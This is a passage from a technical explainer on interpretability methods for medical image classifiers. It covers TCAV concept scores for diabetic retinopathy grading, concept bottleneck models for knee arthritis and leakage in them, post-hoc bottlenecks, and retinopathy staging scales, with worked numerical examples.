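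Penalising the heatmaps raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose λ by its accuracy on the same test, so these gains are probably somewhat too high. Better-looking heatmaps brought little change in behaviour, so a chest X-ray network trained to highlight the lungs might also continue to use side markers.

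The researchers also measured reliance directly, as accuracy on the clothing alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone. Training on clothing-only images produced the most consistent shift towards the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the colour cast, because removing the background leaves the cast on the clothing.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that heatmaps can become less faithful even when a network relies less on a shortcut. With strongly correlated backgrounds, training on clothing-only images improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but all six heatmap methods they tried became worse at identifying which pixels affected the network's output.

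## Testing a diabetic retinopathy network for clinical concepts

A heatmap can mark a haemorrhage in a retinal photograph without showing whether the network responded to it as a haemorrhage or as a dark patch. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) instead lets the user choose a clinical concept and measure whether increasing it in the network's internal representation would raise the logit for a given grade. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy.

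### From example images to a score

The user collects some images that show the concept and some that don't. A program runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and fits a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept direction is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the images with the concept. The images need not come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues used only 30 for some concepts.

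The program then takes images of one class and computes a directional derivative for each. This is the rate at which the class's logit changes as the activations move along the concept direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the list of activations for image x, h is the part of the network that turns them into the logit, and v is the concept direction. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient ∇h is (0.3, −0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S = (0.3 × 0.8) + (−0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18. This is above zero, so the image counts as positive. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images that count as positive, so 45 out of 50 would give 0.9.

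Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images for comparison each time. Meaningless directions should give scores that average about 0.5, so they keep a concept only if a t-test rejects that average. In a network that recognises zebras, the test rejected "dotted" in one layer despite its high score.

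Passing the test doesn't make a concept important, because with enough runs even a small difference from 0.5 can pass. If the scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is 0.6 standard errors from 0.5 after 20 runs and about 3 standard errors after 500.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them with different rates of caption error. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched that reliance. When 50 people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks, they were right only 52% of the time about whether the picture or the caption mattered more, which is close to guessing.

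The caption test was favourable to TCAV because the researchers had shuffled all the other pixels in the images that defined the caption concept, which kept the concept separate from the picture. Lesions in a diseased eye are much harder to separate.

### One network and one doctor

Kim and colleagues compared the retinopathy network's scores with the signs doctors use, and consulted one medical expert about the results. For grade 4, the scores were high for the relevant signs, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists as new vessels with fibrous growth, bleeding in front of the retina or into the vitreous, and scars from panretinal laser treatment. The score was low for beading of the veins, a criterion for grade 3 but not grade 4.

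The match is encouraging, but laser scars are a sign of treatment. A network that relied on them would do worse on untreated eyes and could make the same kind of mistake as the chest X-ray network that used a chest tube as evidence of a pneumothorax.

The results for grade 1 differed from what the expert expected. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA (usually short for "haemorrhages and microaneurysms"), which is more common in grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). Kim and colleagues suggest that the scores help explain this error, and the expert wanted to make the network give HMA less weight for grade 1.

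The score alone doesn't explain the error, because it concerns only the grade 1 logit. A high score means more HMA would raise that logit, which by itself should make the network more likely to choose grade 1. HMA would cause the error only if it raised the grade 2 logit by more. For example, if a small step along the HMA direction raised the grade 1 logit by 0.1 and the grade 2 logit by 0.3, the image would count as positive for grade 1 even though the prediction shifted towards grade 2. Comparing the derivatives of the two logits on the misgraded eyes would be a more direct test.

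### Six lesions in 42,374 photographs

In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) compared TCAV with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the grade from those predictions alone. They used six lesions as concepts: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates (fatty deposits), soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches), intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA, the abnormal small vessels in the criteria for grade 3) and neovascularisation (new vessel growth).

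For TCAV, the researchers trained an ordinary DenseNet-121 using four datasets with a total of 42,374 graded photographs. The concept images came from four datasets with outlined lesions, one of which also had grades. For each lesion, they chose 45 photographs with it and 45 without, and balanced the other lesions between the two groups. They repeated this with 20 different sets of photographs without the lesion. They used only the last block before the output and calculated the scores on 50 test photographs per grade.

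Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1. For grade 4, neovascularisation ranked highest, followed by hard exudates and haemorrhages. For grade 3, every lesion except neovascularisation scored high. These results fit the clinical criteria. For grade 2, the highest scores were for IRMA, soft exudates and microaneurysms, although IRMA is mainly a sign of grade 3. The researchers re-examined the photographs and found IRMA in several labelled grade 2. The network had also graded several grade 3 eyes as grade 2.

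The table compares the models' accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five grades. About 68% of the photographs show no retinopathy, so a program that always output "none" would be right that often but have a balanced accuracy of only 20%. FGADR, with 1,842 photographs, was the only dataset with both grades and all six lesions.

| Model | Accuracy, all four datasets | Balanced accuracy, all four | Accuracy, FGADR | Balanced accuracy, FGADR |
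|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, explained with TCAV | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck with four lesions | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck with six lesions | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The six-lesion bottleneck could train only on FGADR, and it did badly on photographs from elsewhere. Its advantage is that a doctor can correct its lesion predictions. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected them on the FGADR test photographs, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.0%. It reached 69.4% when they corrected only the photographs that the model had misgraded, but a clinic wouldn't know which photographs those were.

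They conclude that TCAV offers the best trade-off between performance and explainability until larger datasets with both kinds of label exist. This is reasonable advice about data, but TCAV leaves the network unchanged, so the first row of the table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and does not measure the quality of TCAV's explanations. The researchers judged the explanations by their agreement with clinical guidelines, which tests their plausibility.

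### Lesions that share a direction

A linear classifier can find a direction that the network never uses. Suppose one unit responds to haemorrhages and another to hard exudates, and the grade 3 logit is twice the first unit's response. The logit's gradient is (2, 0) and the exudate direction is (0, 1), so the directional derivative is 0. TCAV correctly finds no influence, although a linear classifier could detect exudates perfectly from this layer.

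However, if most of the photographs chosen to show exudates also show haemorrhages, and few of the others do, the fitted direction may be closer to (0.7, 0.7). The derivative is then 1.4 for every image, so exudates get the maximum score of 1. The significance test doesn't detect this, because the direction is similar in every run.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such directions entangled. When they re-examined a use of TCAV in skin cancer diagnosis, they found that entanglement made the results uninterpretable and that the choice of images without the concept substantially changed what a direction meant. They recommend measuring how similar the directions for related concepts are and checking that the result makes sense. Balancing the lesions, as Storås and Sundgaard did, addresses the cause, but only for labelled lesions. It also requires many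 photographs to choose from, and only 49 in their data showed neovascularisation.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how far correlations can mislead. They trained a network on photographs of skin, then pasted a picture of a microscope lens onto some of the melanoma test photographs. The lens did not appear in the training photographs, so the network could not have learned to rely on it, but concept directions still gave the lens substantial importance. In another test, they added a timestamp to photographs that contained a shortcut the network did use. The timestamp's importance should have been zero, but with ordinary concept directions it varied between 0.5% and 11% of the total as the correlation changed.

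### Layers, positions and ways of fitting

Scores also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues found that directions for the same concept in two layers generally can't have the same effect on the network. Suppose a ReLU separates the layers. If a unit's value before the ReLU is 2, adding 1 raises the output from 2 to 3, but if the value is −2, adding 1 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed step in the later layer matches both. The researchers recommend testing several layers, whereas the retinopathy comparison used only one.

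Early layers are a particularly poor guide to what a network uses. In the skin experiment, Rane and colleagues found traces of the microscope lens in the early layers of every network they compared, simply because it was in the picture. The lens remained important near the output only in a network that had learned to rely on it.

A direction can represent a concept's position as well as the concept itself. In a convolutional layer, TCAV treats a unit's activations at two positions as separate numbers, so if all the example images have stripes on the left, the direction may mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues use this to test whether a network responds to a concept in the same way wherever it appears. Such a test would suit severe retinopathy, for which one criterion is the number of haemorrhages in each quadrant.

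A direction can also be fitted in several ways. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, and that a simpler method subtracts the average activations of random images from those of the concept images. The two methods can give opposite signs for the same effect. Suppose unit A responds to haemorrhages plus the brightness of the photograph, and unit B to brightness alone. Subtracting B from A detects haemorrhages best, so a classifier's direction is about (0.7, −0.7). But a haemorrhage changes only unit A, so the difference of averages is (1, 0). If the logit's gradient is (0.2, 0.5), the classifier's direction gives −0.21 and the difference of averages gives 0.2. The positive sign is correct, because adding a haemorrhage would raise the logit.

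### A score that counts only signs

The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the derivative. A concept with a derivative of 0.01 on every image scores 1, while one with a derivative of 5 on 60% of images and −0.1 on the rest scores 0.6.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. In the exudate example, even well-balanced photographs would not give a direction of exactly (0, 1). A direction of (0.01, 1) gives a derivative of 0.02 on every image and so a score of 1, while (−0.01, 1) gives −0.02 and a score of 0. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that more data may not help, because the direction becomes more accurate but the sign for a neutral concept remains random.

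The usual remedy is to average the scores from many runs, but dividing the example images among the runs makes each direction noisier. Schnoor and colleagues instead use all the images to fit one direction and replace each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(αS),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply. With α = 10, derivatives of 0.02 and −0.02 count as 0.58 and 0.42, and 0.18 counts as 0.96. Assuming normally distributed derivatives, the researchers prove that one choice of α gives the same average as the many-run method with no more variance. Another choice gives the probability that the true derivative is positive.

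This should make scores near neutral more reproducible. It does less to account for the size of the derivatives, since 0.5 and 5 both count as almost exactly 1 when α is 10. The score for an entangled direction would also be steadier but still misleading.

### Dividing the credit

Rane and colleagues address correlated concepts with a method called ICON, which considers all the labelled concepts together. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, and assigns any overlap to the concept that contributes most. Suppose that, considered separately, haemorrhages explain 40% of the variation and exudates explain 25%, with 20 percentage points shared. ICON then assigns 40% to haemorrhages and 5% to exudates, and the other 55% is unexplained. The method also includes the correct label, such as the grade, alongside the concepts, so a concept that merely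 tends to accompany a grade should be assigned little of the variation.

For the skin network trained on photographs without the microscope lens, ICON attributed less than 1% of the logit to the lens in the last two layers. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0–90% of their melanoma photographs, the lens's share of the logit rose from about 0% to 43%.

ICON was also tested in a simulation where the right answer was known. It was clearly more accurate than the alternatives, but still far from exact. Its errors in two internal layers were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement.

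ICON also identified a shortcut in a network trained to detect binge drinking from brain scans. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

ICON's convention of giving the overlap to the strongest concept reduces false alarms but can hide a real, weaker influence. If a grading network used both haemorrhages and exudates, ICON might attribute nearly everything to haemorrhages. ICON also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, and the unexplained share doesn't show what is missing. Rane and colleagues recommend following up its results with other tests, as they did by retraining the drinking network.

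### Finding concepts automatically

Collecting images for every concept takes time, so *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates it. A language model lists visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a second model finds and outlines them in photographs. The method keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and passes a threshold for how much of the object it covers. On ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts. Each concept's direction is the difference between the average activations of 100 outlined pieces that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts.

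The average cosine similarity between a direction and new examples of its concept was 0.68 with outlined pieces of images and 0.59 with whole images. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 50 raised the similarity from 0.55 to 0.68 in one network, but 200 examples raised it only to 0.71.

Storås and Sundgaard also tried cropping their photographs around the lesions and found no significant difference in the scores. However, they kept every crop at least 520 pixels wide and high, so they removed very little from low-resolution photographs.

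In one study, 58 participants matched a highlighted ConEx concept to the right one of five candidates 72% of the time, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier automatic methods. ConEx also combines its concepts into a heatmap, which did slightly better on the deletion test than eight other heatmap methods.

The filter that tidies the concepts may also remove the ones an auditor most needs to see. A copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph, for example, covers none of the horse, and a language model asked to describe horses is unlikely to suggest it. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx only on ordinary photographs and pictures of artificial birds. Microaneurysms cover a tiny part of the retina, so a version for retinal images would probably need a different threshold.

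### Auditing the concepts themselves

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems that report concepts directly base those reports on the right parts of a retinal photograph. The researchers examined MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answered questions about the photograph. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions, blacked out 50 combinations of them, and recorded how the system's confidence in each concept changed. They then fitted a surrogate to these changes, much as LIME does for a class score.

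If a report of blood vessels depends on the vessels, covering more of them should change the report more. For the vision-language model, the correlation between how much was covered and how much the report changed was 0.58–0.71 for vessels across four datasets. For lesions it was 0.18–0.45 and not statistically significant in any dataset. MedSAM's correlation for lesions was higher, at 0.41–0.62, but significant in only two datasets.

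Mollapour and colleagues also stamped a hospital logo on the photographs, which should have made no difference. For MedSAM's lesions, the explanations before and after adding the logo had an overlap of only 0.25–0.51, where 1 means no change. The vision-language model's lesion explanations changed less, with an overlap of 0.67–1.00, although they were more weakly linked to the lesions.

Seven regions are too coarse to isolate an individual microaneurysm, and black patches may affect a system's output for reasons unrelated to the concept. The single label "lesion" also covers findings that belong to different grades. Neither system assigned a grade, so the experiment tests the link between the photograph and the reported concept. TCAV instead tests the link between a concept and the grade. Mollapour and colleagues add that even a strong correlation would not prove that a concept caused a model's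 output, and they suggest altering the concepts themselves to test for causation.

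## Predicting knee arthritis and bird species through named concepts

TCAV looks for clinical concepts in a network that was not trained to use them. A concept bottleneck model is trained to score named concepts, such as bone spurs, and computes its answer only from those scores. Researchers had built such models before, but ordinary networks became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* because a doctor can correct the model's score for a single concept and see how the diagnosis changes.

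### From image to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck by resizing one layer so that it has one unit per concept. If g is the part that turns an image x into concept scores and f is the part that turns the scores into an answer, the prediction is f(g(x)). Every training image needs a label for each concept as well as for the answer. The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts:

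- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to predict the answer from g's scores.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_answer + λ L_concepts, where the first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concept scores.

Joint training produces an ordinary network that does not use the concepts when λ is close to zero, and it approaches sequential training when λ is very large. After training, f receives g's scores in all three cases.

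One task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten graded signs of arthritis as concepts. These were bone spurs, dense bone and narrowing of the joint space, each at particular places in the knee. The other task was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, as concepts. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

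| Model | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck models predicted knee arthritis at least as accurately as the ordinary network, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. All three were less accurate than the ordinary network at identifying bird species, though joint training removed most of the difference.

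The bottlenecks also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear classifiers fitted to the ordinary network's activations, the method TCAV uses to find its directions. The average error on the knee concepts was 0.53 for the bottlenecks and 0.68 for the linear classifiers. On bird attributes, the error rates were about 3% and 9%.

The bird concept labels depended on the species labels. Labels for individual birds were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged. The attributes therefore work as a code for the species.

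In the knee data, radiologists recorded most of the signs only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers set the missing values to "absent". A label of "no bone spurs" can therefore mean that nobody recorded whether the knee had spurs. The labels could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades.

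Concepts can also partly reduce a network's dependence on shortcuts, such as the background of an image. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training.

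### Correcting a concept

Suppose f computes a knee's grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, and g scores narrowing as 2 and spurs as 1. The predicted grade is 1.6. A radiologist who thinks the narrowing score should be 1 can change it, which lowers the grade to 1.0.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent bottleneck did best, because its last step had been trained on true labels. Corrections helped with birds too, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes.

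These gains depend on the person always being right. One reader recorded most of the knee signs, so another radiologist would probably disagree with some of the labels.

In one joint model, corrections slightly increased the error. The researchers had set λ to 0.01 on the knee task, so training put much more weight on the grade than on the concepts. The concept scores no longer matched their names well, and f could not properly use the true values.

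### Severity in the decimals

Suppose severe knees score 0.9 on "bone spurs present" and moderate knees score 0.7. Both scores mean that bone spurs are present, but the last step can separate the two grades with a cutoff at 0.8. The model's output would list bone spurs for both knees, even though the difference in grade came from whatever raised the score from 0.7 to 0.9, such as a narrower joint space. This is called leakage, which means that concept scores carry information beyond whether the named concepts are present.

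Leakage also undermines corrections. If a radiologist agreed that the moderate knee had bone spurs and entered a score of 1, the grade would change to severe.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee task. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts. When f received the true value of that concept, the error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across concepts. Independent bottlenecks did about as well, at 0.58–0.79. Joint bottlenecks had errors of 0.44–0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. In the joint bottlenecks, a single score meant to describe one sign, such as a bone spur, carried most of the information the model could extract about the grade.

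With all ten concepts, leakage could reduce the error much less, and the joint model's error was only 0.02 below the independent model's. Predicting from the true values of all ten gave an error of 0.16, so most of the remaining error came from estimating the concepts from the X-ray.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for individual bird concepts. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence, because the heatmap methods may be at fault. But g could have learned to use other parts of the bird, because all birds of a species had the same wing label, and any part that revealed the species would help to predict that label.

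Training the two parts separately does not prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a bottleneck to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so f should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The concept scores varied with how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave f some information about the digit.

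In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. When those two differ, the third determines the answer. A model given only the true values of the first two can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so the scores for the two named facts must also have contained information about the third. Someone reading the last step's weights would also have overestimated the importance of one of the named facts.

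Missing concepts are a problem in practice. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 recorded knee signs, including cysts, because those signs were too rare for a network to learn.

### Putting a number on leakage

Leakage can make a model more accurate, so accuracy alone won't reveal it. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to measure it, often using mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when

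I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the answer. Suppose half of a set of knees are moderate, half are severe, and all have bone spurs. The true concept is always yes, so it reveals 0 bits about the grade. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 reveal the grade completely, which is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed a measure of this kind and tested it mainly on artificial data. The measure rose and fell as expected, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares accuracies instead. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, measures how much better the model's concept scores predict the answer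 than the concepts' true values do, and averages the differences, counting negative ones as 0. A result of 0 means the scores never predict the answer better than the true values. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the answer.

A low leakage score does not mean that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied an information-based measure of leakage to four designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a design whose concept scores do not explain its answer, because it predicts the answer from the image instead.

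### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Labelling every concept in every training image takes a lot of work. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this by starting with a trained network and freezing its weights. It computes each concept score from the network's activations, usually with a linear function much like a TCAV concept direction, then trains a new final step to predict the answer from the scores.

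The concept directions can come from a separate collection of labelled images, such as Broden, which Network Dissection used, or a model trained on images and text can label the concepts in the task's own images. Either way, the result is a new classifier built on the original network's features, so an explanation of its answers does not necessarily explain the original network's answers.

Some of these models lose little accuracy when their concept labels are wrong. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested several designs with shuffled concept labels. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept labels from a model instead of people, was almost as accurate as with the correct labels. The accuracy of a bottleneck that allows only yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance. Giving the models the true values of all the concepts made the yes-or-no design more accurate but the label-free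 one much less accurate.

### Why random concepts can work

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones. On four image datasets, accuracy rose towards that of a network without a bottleneck as they added random directions. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random directions.

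The simplest case has two units whose activations are always (z, 2z), where z varies from image to image. A random direction of (0.5, −1) gives each image the score

0.5z − 2z = −1.5z.

Dividing the score by −1.5 gives z, which determines both activations. If the original network computed a logit of 3 × (first unit) + (second unit) = 5z, the new last step can reproduce that logit exactly by multiplying the score by −10/3. The accuracy would be the same whether the score was labeled "striped" or "has wings".

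Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but their activations tend to vary together, much as the two units do here. Suppose each activation in a layer is a weighted sum of the same m numbers. The list of activations is then a = Uz, where z holds the m numbers and U is a fixed grid of weights. Multiplying a by a grid P of random directions gives the scores c = PUz. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, with at least m random directions, the last step can almost always undo PU to recover z and then apply the original network's final layer.

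Real activations fit this description only roughly. If they lie on a curved surface, a similar result suggests that a modest number of random directions still preserves their geometry, but the last step may need to be more complicated than a weighted sum. The experiments used a weighted sum for this step, and the activations became easier to reconstruct as the number of directions grew.

Named concepts may still be meaningful, but a bottleneck can achieve good accuracy without them, so good accuracy is poor evidence that they mean anything.

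### When scores drift from their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore checked the concept scores directly. They call a set of scores faithful if it matches the true concepts in the task's images. This definition doesn't cover whether the answer depends on those concepts.

They identify two main sources of error. One is a difference between the images that define the concepts and the images in the task. Stripes on fabric may not produce the same activations as stripes on a bird, so a direction that detects the first may fail on the second. To measure the difference, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference is 2(1 − 2ε). An error rate of 0.5, which is guessing, gives 0, and 0.1 gives 1.6. This estimate needs no concept labels for the task's images. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy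 was above 0.9 on artificial images and above 0.85 in a comparison of Broden with the bird photographs.

The other source is systematic mistakes by the model that labels the concepts. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but if the model labels every image with water as containing a boat, the fitted direction will partly represent water.

The researchers measure this by correlating the labelling errors with the network's activations. Suppose a unit that responds to water has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four images. If the labelling model wrongly adds a boat to both images with water, the errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their correlation with the activations is 1. If it wrongly adds a boat to one of those images and misses a real boat in the other, the errors are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 0. Unlike the first measure, this one requires the true labels.

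Tests of the effect on whole bottlenecks used artificial images of single objects from 36 classes, such as red striped squares. The table compares the learned last step with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Images and labels that defined the concepts | Concepts correct in the task | Answers correct, learned last step | Answers correct, true rule |
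|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, with 25% random errors in the labels | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
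| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned last step was almost always right, even when the true rule did little better than guessing. Its accuracy alone would have made all eight bottlenecks look equally good.

The more direct measures do not always agree. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, gave concept scores that were 85% correct but almost useless as inputs to the true rule. It often missed concepts that were present, but each object has only a few of the possible colours, shapes and textures, so a model that rarely detects a concept will still be right about most of them. Grounding DINO's labelling errors also had the lowest average correlation with the activations (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although its bottleneck did worst under the true rule.

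Comparing each concept direction with a reference direction was no more dependable. As expected, the cosine similarity was higher when the concept images came from the task (0.96) than when they were visually different (0.47). But it was only 0.02 for the bottleneck trained with random label errors, even though its concepts were 98% correct. This measure therefore can't fairly compare bottlenecks fitted in different ways.

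### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before the last step uses it. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 then both become 1, which removes the information about severity that the decimals carried. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. The model was still highly accurate with decimal scores, but with rounded ones its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, as expected from uninformative concepts.

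When the concepts are informative but incomplete, the same rounding lowers accuracy, which users may not want. It also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". Some extra information can still leak through, because ten yes-or-no scores can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

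Another approach adds unnamed concepts that can carry whatever the named ones miss. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined these with yes-or-no named concepts and a concept predictor that accounts for how concepts occur together. They report that this made yes-or-no bottlenecks as accurate as ones with decimal scores, without harming the concept predictions or the ability to correct them. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), however, says that adding unnamed concepts sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct concept predictions.

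If an unnamed concept also carries information about bone spurs, correcting the bone-spur score changes only part of what the model uses. In the experiment with three facts, Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to represent the missing fact, but it did not do so reliably and sometimes carried information about the other two. Their named concepts had decimal scores, so the result may not apply fully to the yes-or-no design. Even if the spare unit worked perfectly, part of the answer would still depend on an unnamed concept that a doctor couldn't check.

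Checking the scores against labelled concepts in the task's own images is more informative, but it requires the labels that post-hoc bottlenecks were meant to avoid. This is still practical in some cases, because a test set can be much smaller than a training set. Even perfect scores don't rule out leakage. In the first row of the table, every concept was correct, but the learned last step still scored 0.56 on a version of Schoen and colleagues' measure of reliance on irrelevant concepts. The true rule scores 0 because it uses only the relevant concepts. Such a rule is easy to write for red striped squares, but harder for Kellgren-Lawrence grades, which different studies have described in different ways.

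## Disease stages as outputs: what a grade explains and what it leaves out

A concept bottleneck outputs signs such as bone spurs along with its answer, but many medical networks output only a disease stage, such as "severe diabetic retinopathy". A stage can look like an explanation in itself because it is a clinical term with a published meaning, unlike a logit of 4.7, which a doctor couldn't interpret.

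### What doctors gain from a shared grade

Doctors already share the international retinopathy scale, and Optometric Management's *staging and practical management of diabetic retinopathy* treats correct staging as the basis for judging risk and deciding when to refer a patient to a specialist. Grades also help predict progression and guide treatment. For severe retinopathy (grade 3), *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities in Predicting Progression* estimates that about 17% of eyes develop high-risk proliferative disease within a year and 44% within three years. *Preventing sight loss from proliferative diabetic retinopathy* (2015) recommends laser treatment from this stage onwards, particularly for patients who may not return for regular check-ups.

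Published criteria also give a doctor grounds for disagreeing with the network's grade. If the network outputs "mild" and the photograph clearly shows a haemorrhage, the grade is wrong, because an eye at the mild stage has only microaneurysms. A doctor can't check a heatmap this way, because no clinical standard defines how bright a region should be.

The doctor needs to know which scale the network uses. In *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, Cleland (2023) sets the international scale beside the Scottish and English ones. The code R3 means the second-highest grade in Scotland but the highest, proliferative disease, in England. The scales also have different thresholds. An eye with five blot haemorrhages in the upper half of the retina, five in the lower half and no other damage is moderate on the international scale. The same eye is R3 in Scotland,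 where four haemorrhages in each half are enough for that grade. Cleland matches the Scottish R3 to "severe" on the international scale.

### Different routes to "severe"

Doctors call the criteria for severe retinopathy the 4-2-1 rule, after the number of quadrants in which each sign must appear. On the international scale, an eye with no sign of grade 4 is severe if

h > 20 or v ≥ 2 or m ≥ 1,

where h is the number of haemorrhages in the quadrant that has the fewest, v is the number of quadrants with definite beading of the veins, and m is the number with prominent abnormal small vessels (IRMA). An American version in *The Threshold of the Severity of Diabetic Retinopathy* requires "severe" haemorrhages and microaneurysms in all four quadrants instead of a fixed count. The table applies the international rule to three invented eyes.

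| Eye | Haemorrhages in the four quadrants | Quadrants with beading | Quadrants with IRMA | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 22, 30, 24 | 0 | 0 | Severe |
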